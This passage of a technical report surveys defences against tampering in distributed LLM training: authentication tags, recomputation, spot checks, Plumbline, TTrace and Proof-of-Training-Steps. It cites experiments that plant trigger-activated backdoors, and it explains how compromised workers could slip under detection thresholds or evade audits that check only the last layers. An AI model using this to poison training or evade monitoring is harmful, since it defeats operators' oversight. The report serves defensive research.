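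A validator tested a sample of the participants' contributions by measuring the loss on small batches before and after applying each one. It also checked that a contribution lowered the loss more on the participant's assigned text than on other text, which discourages copying. The system then rescaled contributions relative to their median norm, so no participant could dominate through size alone.

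*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) used the same scoring method for a model with 1.2 billion weights. The scores varied greatly from step to step, but the ranking of participants was more consistent, so the system keeps a rating over time.

These checks should stop useless or destructive contributions, and the finished 72-billion-weight model scored about as well as the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on standard tests. But like the usual training curves, the checks rely on ordinary loss and size, so they could miss a small change that affects the model's behavior only when a trigger is present.

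The table compares the main experiments with this run:

| Study | Attacker | Model size (weights) | Training stage | Signals watched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ersoy and colleagues | One of four pipeline stages | 1 billion | Fine-tuning | Validation loss, safety of answers | Loss barely changed; safe answers fell from 80% to 6% with the trigger |
| Dolatabadi and colleagues | 25–37.5% of workers at attacked stages | 0.4–4 billion | Pretraining | Messages between stages, validation loss | Caught most sabotage; missed sign changes in activation gradients |
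| Blagoev and colleagues | Source of 25% of shared answers | 1.5 billion, with some tests at 3 billion | Reinforcement learning | Rewards, content of answers | Up to 100% success without defences; defences stopped most attacks |
| Malinovsky and colleagues | Two of nine workers | 38 million | Training from scratch | Perplexity on held-out text | Strongest attack raised the loss by 0.033 per byte with Muon |
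| *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* | Three of 20 workers | 0.4 million | Training from scratch | Validation perplexity | Perplexity of about 10–12 with every method |
| Lidin and colleagues | Unknown; anyone could join | 72 billion | Pretraining | Effect of each contribution on loss, size of contributions | Test scores similar to those of centrally trained models |

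## Which checks catch changes that the curves miss?

Two kinds of check don't rely on the loss or the gradient norm. Message authentication shows whether a gradient was changed in transit, and recomputing the gradient shows whether the sender calculated it correctly.

### How a keyed tag works

In message authentication, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message and sends it with the message. The receiver recomputes the tag from the message it receives and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Altering the last digit of one value in a gradient causes a mismatch as surely as replacing the whole gradient. An attacker without the key would have to guess the tag, and a 128-bit tag has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

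Fast training networks don't encrypt traffic or check it with a secret key by default. Many use RDMA, which lets machines write into each other's memory without involving the main processor. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) explains that RDMA has no built-in encryption. On Ethernet, its packets carry only cyclic redundancy checks, which use no secret key.

The usual algorithm for adding protection is AES-GCM, which encrypts a message and computes a tag that exposes changes to it. The tag is necessary because this type of encryption alone lets an attacker flip bits in values they can't read.

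Operators also need to plan for weaknesses in AES-GCM. Every message needs a nonce, a number the sender never reuses with the same key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a single repeat could let an attacker work out the secret key. According to IETF's *GCM-SST* (2025), a draft internet standard, forgery becomes more likely with longer messages, and one success exposes a subkey that makes later forgeries easy. Still, the chance of forging a one-megabyte message with a 128-bit tag is only about 2 × 10⁻³⁴ per attempt.

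A valid tag doesn't prove that a message is new, since an attacker could record an old message and send it again. MACsec, a standard for protecting Ethernet links, deals with this by numbering packets. In test examples from IEEE, the tag covers the addresses, the security header and the data, even when the data is not encrypted.

Tags also can't stop an attacker from blocking messages. In ordinary data parallelism, a missing gradient stalls the run, which operators would notice. But Decoupled DiLoCo merges contributions from whichever sites have reported, so blocking one site's messages could shift training towards the other sites' data.

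### Link-level and end-to-end protection

MACsec works from port to port, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* explains. On a direct line between two sites, it protects against a tapped fibre. If the traffic passes through a switch, the switch removes the protection and reapplies it for the next link, so a compromised switch could alter the data in between.

End-to-end protection, commonly IPsec, keeps the keys at the two endpoints, so the switches between them can't change data undetected. *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*, from Semiconductor Engineering, notes that IPsec does not distinguish between jobs that share a network, and describes a newer security layer in the Ultra Ethernet standard that is meant to fix this.

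A tag only detects changes made after it is computed. If the network card computes the tag, a fault or malicious program can change the gradient on its way from the GPU to the card, and the card will tag the altered version. Confidential computing starts the protection inside the processor packages, so even the machine's operating system can't read or alter the data unnoticed.

In a ring exchange, each GPU checks the tag on the partial sum it receives, decrypts the sum, adds its own values, and encrypts and tags the result. The tags protect every message but don't show whether any GPU did the addition correctly.

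### What authentication costs

AES-GCM adds little computation to training. *Technical Options* estimates that it takes roughly 75 operations per byte, or about 5 × 10¹³ operations for a 680-gigabyte gradient. Training a 340-billion-weight model on a batch of 4 million tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations. In practice, most of the overhead comes from delays in moving the data.

Those delays depend on the hardware. In *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), AES encryption in the network card added 25 nanoseconds and kept the link at full speed, whereas encryption on the main processor ran at about 3.6 gigabytes per second. In NVIDIA's two-site design, a server with eight GPUs would send about 3.5 gigabytes per step, which the main processor would take about a second to encrypt at that rate.

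The best measurements on current GPUs come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, who work for a vendor in this field. They trained models on one server with eight GPUs, with and without confidential computing:

| Model | Step without protection | Step with protection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
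| 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, with only some active for each token | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

They attribute the slowdown entirely to encrypted communication between the GPUs. These runs exchanged data within the layers throughout each step, so protecting only the gradient exchange might cause less of a slowdown. But the measurements don't cover traffic between machines, which matters most for an attacker who tampers with data in transit. In this mode, GPUs can't exchange data directly with the network card, so each transfer has to go through the main processors at both ends, which could be considerably slower.

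Software encryption can slow training far more. For *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), Lee, Wang and colleagues wrote their own encryption routines because NVIDIA had not released suitable multi-GPU drivers. On four GPUs, a training step took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2 XL.

Much of the slowdown came from the number of messages. With n GPUs and k exchanges per step, each GPU encrypts or decrypts data 4k(n − 1) times, which is 1,704 times for GPT-2 XL. Combining the gradients into fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown to about threefold. Each GPU also processed only one training example per step, so there was little computation relative to the time spent on encryption and decryption. Asad and Grunseid's results are better evidence for hardware with built-in encryption.

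The tags' security also depends on how machines agree on their keys. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced finding mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. They recommend moving faster to post-quantum standards, which they say the weaknesses do not affect. Those standards replace methods for exchanging keys and proving identity, so the weaknesses probably lie there and not in AES. An operator should therefore include the key exchange between training sites in that move. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had earlier reported a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds, but the attack did not affect any system in use.

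### Why a compromised worker can still cheat

Authentication catches changes made by an attacker who controls only the link. It doesn't show whether a worker's values are correct, because a compromised worker has the keys and can attach a valid tag to a false gradient.

Giving each pair of machines its own key makes records of each worker more reliable, because an attacker on the network can't send altered gradients under different honest workers' names. A single key for the whole run wouldn't prevent this, because any worker could impersonate any other.

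### Recomputing a worker's step

A second machine can check a worker by repeating its step with the same weights, text and random seeds, then comparing the two gradients. Gradient noise cancels out because both machines use the same text. In the earlier example with 128 workers, the gradients of two honest workers typically differed by 8 times the length of the full gradient, G. If rounding changes a gradient by 0.5% of its length, two correct computations of the same worker's gradient would differ by only about 0.03 times the length of G.

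A checker that recomputes a worker's gradient has to compare its result with what the other workers received, because a compromised worker could send an altered gradient and keep a correct copy to show the checker. In a ring exchange, the worker sends a partial sum, so the checker has to subtract the sum the worker received from the sum it sent to find the worker's own contribution. Authenticated records of both messages would let the checker do this without trusting the worker's own report.

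In full duplication, every worker has a second machine that repeats all its steps. This roughly doubles the computation, which is why SENTINEL doesn't use it. A shadow replica is a spare machine that repeats one worker's steps. In a run with 128 workers, one shadow replica adds about 0.8% to the computation. If it moves to a random worker at each step, it checks each worker about once every 128 steps. Spot checks let the operator choose any fraction of steps to repeat.

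When two machines disagree, the operator needs a trusted machine or a third result to tell which is wrong. The cloud provider that worked with Ma and colleagues avoids this problem in its routine tests by running a small language-model training job and comparing the output with known correct values. But these tests run only when a machine is idle, and an attacker that recognised a test could behave correctly while it ran.

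Recomputation also can't detect harmful text that is part of the agreed training data. Both machines would compute the same correct gradient from it.

### How many steps to check

Suppose the operator checks each of a worker's steps with probability p, and the worker cheats on k steps. Each of those steps escapes a check with probability 1 − p. If the choices are independent, all k escape with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching the worker at least once is

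1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Steps on which the worker cheats | 0.1% checked | 1% checked | 5% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 400 | 33% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If the operator checks a fraction p of steps, the chance of detection reaches 95% after about 3/p dishonest steps, which is 300 steps when p is 1%. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching slow, repeated tampering than a change made in a few steps. In the earlier example, a bias of 0.05 standard deviations took 400 steps to match the accumulated noise in one worker's record. By then, checking 1% of steps would have caught the worker with 98% probability, provided each check could detect a change of that size.

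When workers cheat together, the operator has more chances to catch one. If 13 workers cheat for 300 steps, they produce 3,900 dishonest computations. With a 0.1% chance of checking each one, the operator would catch at least one with 98% probability.

The formula holds only if the worker can't predict which steps the operator will check. A worker who knows that the operator checks every hundredth step can send correct gradients on those steps and tamper with others. The operator should therefore decide whether to check a step after the worker has sent its gradient, which requires keeping the old weights, or a way to reconstruct them, until the decision is made.

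The formula also assumes that a check always reveals cheating. If a check detects a change only with probability q, p becomes pq. The same correction applies if the attacker controls some of the checking machines. If a quarter of them are compromised, a 1% checking rate is effectively 0.75%.

False alarms limit how sensitive each check can be. Checking 128 workers on 1% of 450,000 steps requires 576,000 comparisons. Even a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would produce about six false alarms, so the alarm threshold has to be well above ordinary rounding differences.

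### The smallest change a comparison can show

The noise floor determines how small a change recomputation can reveal, since a difference below it gives no evidence of a fault.

Wen and colleagues apply this idea in Plumbline's step check. The check runs one training step on the first few layers of a model and compares the result with that of the model's own reference code, which runs at higher precision on an ordinary processor. For each group of layers, such as the attention layers, the check calculates s, the length of the gradient error divided by the length of the reference gradient.

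Two measurements give the noise floor. F₁ is the difference between two runs with identical settings, and F₂ is the difference between the reference code at 16-bit and 32-bit precision. The check fails if

s > 4 max(F₁, F₂).

The check fails any step whose error is more than 4 times the larger floor. In tests of three models in three software frameworks, runs with no known defect had errors up to 3.44 times the floor. Steps that had a known defect and failed the check had errors of at least 4.35 times the floor. The 4.35 minimum is little evidence of how well the rule separates good and bad runs, because every failing step must be above 4, and a defect with an error of 3 times the floor would have passed. The 3.44 maximum is more useful, but it is only slightly below the limit.

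If a similar rule were the only check on a worker, the worker could add an error almost four times as large as the noise floor. With a floor of 0.5% of the gradient's length, an error of about 1.9% at right angles to the rounding difference would barely pass. The earlier bias of 0.05 standard deviations would fail because it is about 5% of the length of a noisy gradient, but a bias of 0.01 standard deviations would pass.

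Adding up the differences over many checks could reveal smaller biases. If rounding errors vary randomly, a constant bias one tenth the size of the noise floor would equal the accumulated rounding error after 100 checks. This works less well when the two machines use different chips or software, because their rounding may differ in the same direction each time.

Wen and colleagues did not test Plumbline's rule against attackers. For some of their other checks, they insert a fault into a copy of the data and accept a pass only if the check catches that fault. An operator could test a tampering alarm the same way.

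### When any difference counts

Bitwise-deterministic training fixes the order of operations, which removes numerical noise between runs. Ma and colleagues did this with the XLA compiler. Their healthy machines produced identical results, so a single differing bit revealed a fault.

Two machines can also compare gradients by exchanging cryptographic hashes of a few dozen bytes instead of the full gradients. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of the data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different hash. A mismatch doesn't show where the error is, but OpGuard, a tool that Wen and colleagues describe, can find the first operation whose result differs between two comparable runs.

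The same method can compare the copies of the model in a data-parallel run. It would reveal a change that reached only some copies, but not one that entered the shared gradient total before it went to every worker.

Exact comparison requires the same software and usually the same type of hardware, and changing how the work is split between machines can change the rounding. A match shows only that both machines followed the same program. If the program has a bug, both will produce the same wrong answer, which is why Plumbline uses independent reference code.

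### TTrace

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, addressed bugs that appear when software splits a model across several machines. Their tool compares one step of distributed training with the same step on a single device:

1. It runs the single-device version twice, the second time with tiny random changes to the input, to estimate how much rounding errors grow from layer to layer.
2. It runs the distributed version with the original input and reassembles the pieces that the different machines computed.
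3. It compares results throughout the model and flags differences larger than the estimated rounding errors.
4. To locate a bug, it gives each part of the model the correct input, so errors from earlier parts can't spread.

TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs in the test. It also found three new bugs in widely used NVIDIA software, and NVIDIA confirmed them. In one example, a faulty run's loss and gradient norm stayed close to a correct run's for thousands of steps. The loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3%, while TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds.

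The bugs that Jiang and colleagues plotted caused errors of tens of percent, about 100 times the rounding error of a single 16-bit number. This is strong evidence that large errors inside a model can leave the loss and gradient norm curves looking almost normal, but weak evidence that TTrace would find small errors.

The method also depends on rounding errors growing slowly. In theory, gradient errors grow by at most a factor C per layer. Over 128 layers, a C of 1.01 would multiply the rounding error by about 3.6, but a C of 1.05 would multiply it by more than 500 and could hide even a serious bug. In the models tested, the measured errors stayed small.

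TTrace needs a version of the model that fits on one device, so it can only test a very large model in a smaller form. It also checks the software, not the machines in the actual run, so a compromised worker could compute correctly during the test and return tampered gradients later.

### Proof-of-Training-Steps

In older methods, known as proof of learning, the trainer saves checkpoints and a record of the training. An auditor later repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and compares the weights. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) notes that this takes too much computation for large language models and works poorly against small changes to the weights. Rounding differences can grow over the many steps between checkpoints, so the auditor has to accept larger differences, which can hide a small deliberate change.

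Proof-of-Training-Steps checks individual training steps. The trainer reports the starting weights, the data, the settings and the new weights. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layer, or the last few, and compares those weights with the trainer's. Repeated honest runs determine how large a difference is acceptable.

Freezing the earlier layers and checking only the gradients of the last ones saves time because the auditor needs the whole forward pass but only a small part of the backward pass. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, which fits the reported result that checking was up to three times as fast as training. For a single step, freezing the earlier layers does not change the gradients of the last ones. Over several steps, however, the frozen layers become outdated, and Seddik and colleagues found that detection became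 less reliable.

They tested four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The trainer claimed to use clean data but secretly included examples that taught the model to refuse harmless requests when a trigger was present. The table shows how often each model refused after one training step with 10% or 25% poisoned examples:

| Model | 10% poisoned, with trigger | 10% poisoned, without trigger | 25% poisoned, with trigger | 25% poisoned, without trigger |
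|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 56% | 8% | 88% | 32% |
| Falcon 3, 1B | 43% | 11% | 70% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 16% | 6% | 69% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 25% | 9% | 84% | 46% |

Checking only the last layer revealed 10% data poisoning in every model except Llama, where the difference became clear only at 50%. By 25%, the backdoor in Llama already worked on most requests. Checking a few more layers improved detection. The method also detected up to three extra training steps that the trainer hid from the auditor.

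Many of these backdoors were not very well hidden. At 25%, three of the four models refused at least a fifth of harmless requests even without the trigger, which ordinary testing would probably reveal. The experiments used only fine-tuning and required the trainer and auditor to have identical hardware.

The method has a more basic gap when gradients are altered directly. Poisoned text changes the gradients throughout the model, including the last layers, but a compromised worker could compute the last layers correctly and alter only earlier ones. The check would then find no difference, and each later check would start from the altered weights as if they were correct. In Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the attacker controlled only the second of four stages. An auditor worried about this would have to include randomly chosen earlier layers or recompute the full gradient, which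 would take away much of the saving.

### Choosing a check

The costs in the table come from different tests, so they are only a rough guide to the cost for a large run.

| Check | Source of error it addresses | Cost | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link-level authentication | Changes on a tapped line | Small with suitable network hardware; not measured for a full training run | The keys, the ports and any switches between links |
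| End-to-end authentication | Changes anywhere between the two endpoints | 11–24% longer steps on one server, including encryption; unknown between servers | The keys and both endpoints |
| Comparing hashes of model copies | Errors that reach only some copies | Little data to send, but requires deterministic training | The machines that report the hashes |
| Full duplication | Hardware faults and compromised workers | About twice the computation | The second machines and the shared data and software |
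| Spot checks | Repeated faults or cheating by workers | About 1% more computation to check 1% of steps | The checking machines and the secrecy of the choice |
| Plumbline's step check | Software bugs, before a run | One step on the first few layers for each setting | The reference code |
| TTrace | Bugs in distributed software, before a run | 54 seconds in one test | The single-device version |
| Proof-of-Training-Steps | Undeclared data or extra steps that affect the last layers | As little as a third of the time of each checked step | The auditor, the starting weights and the declared data |
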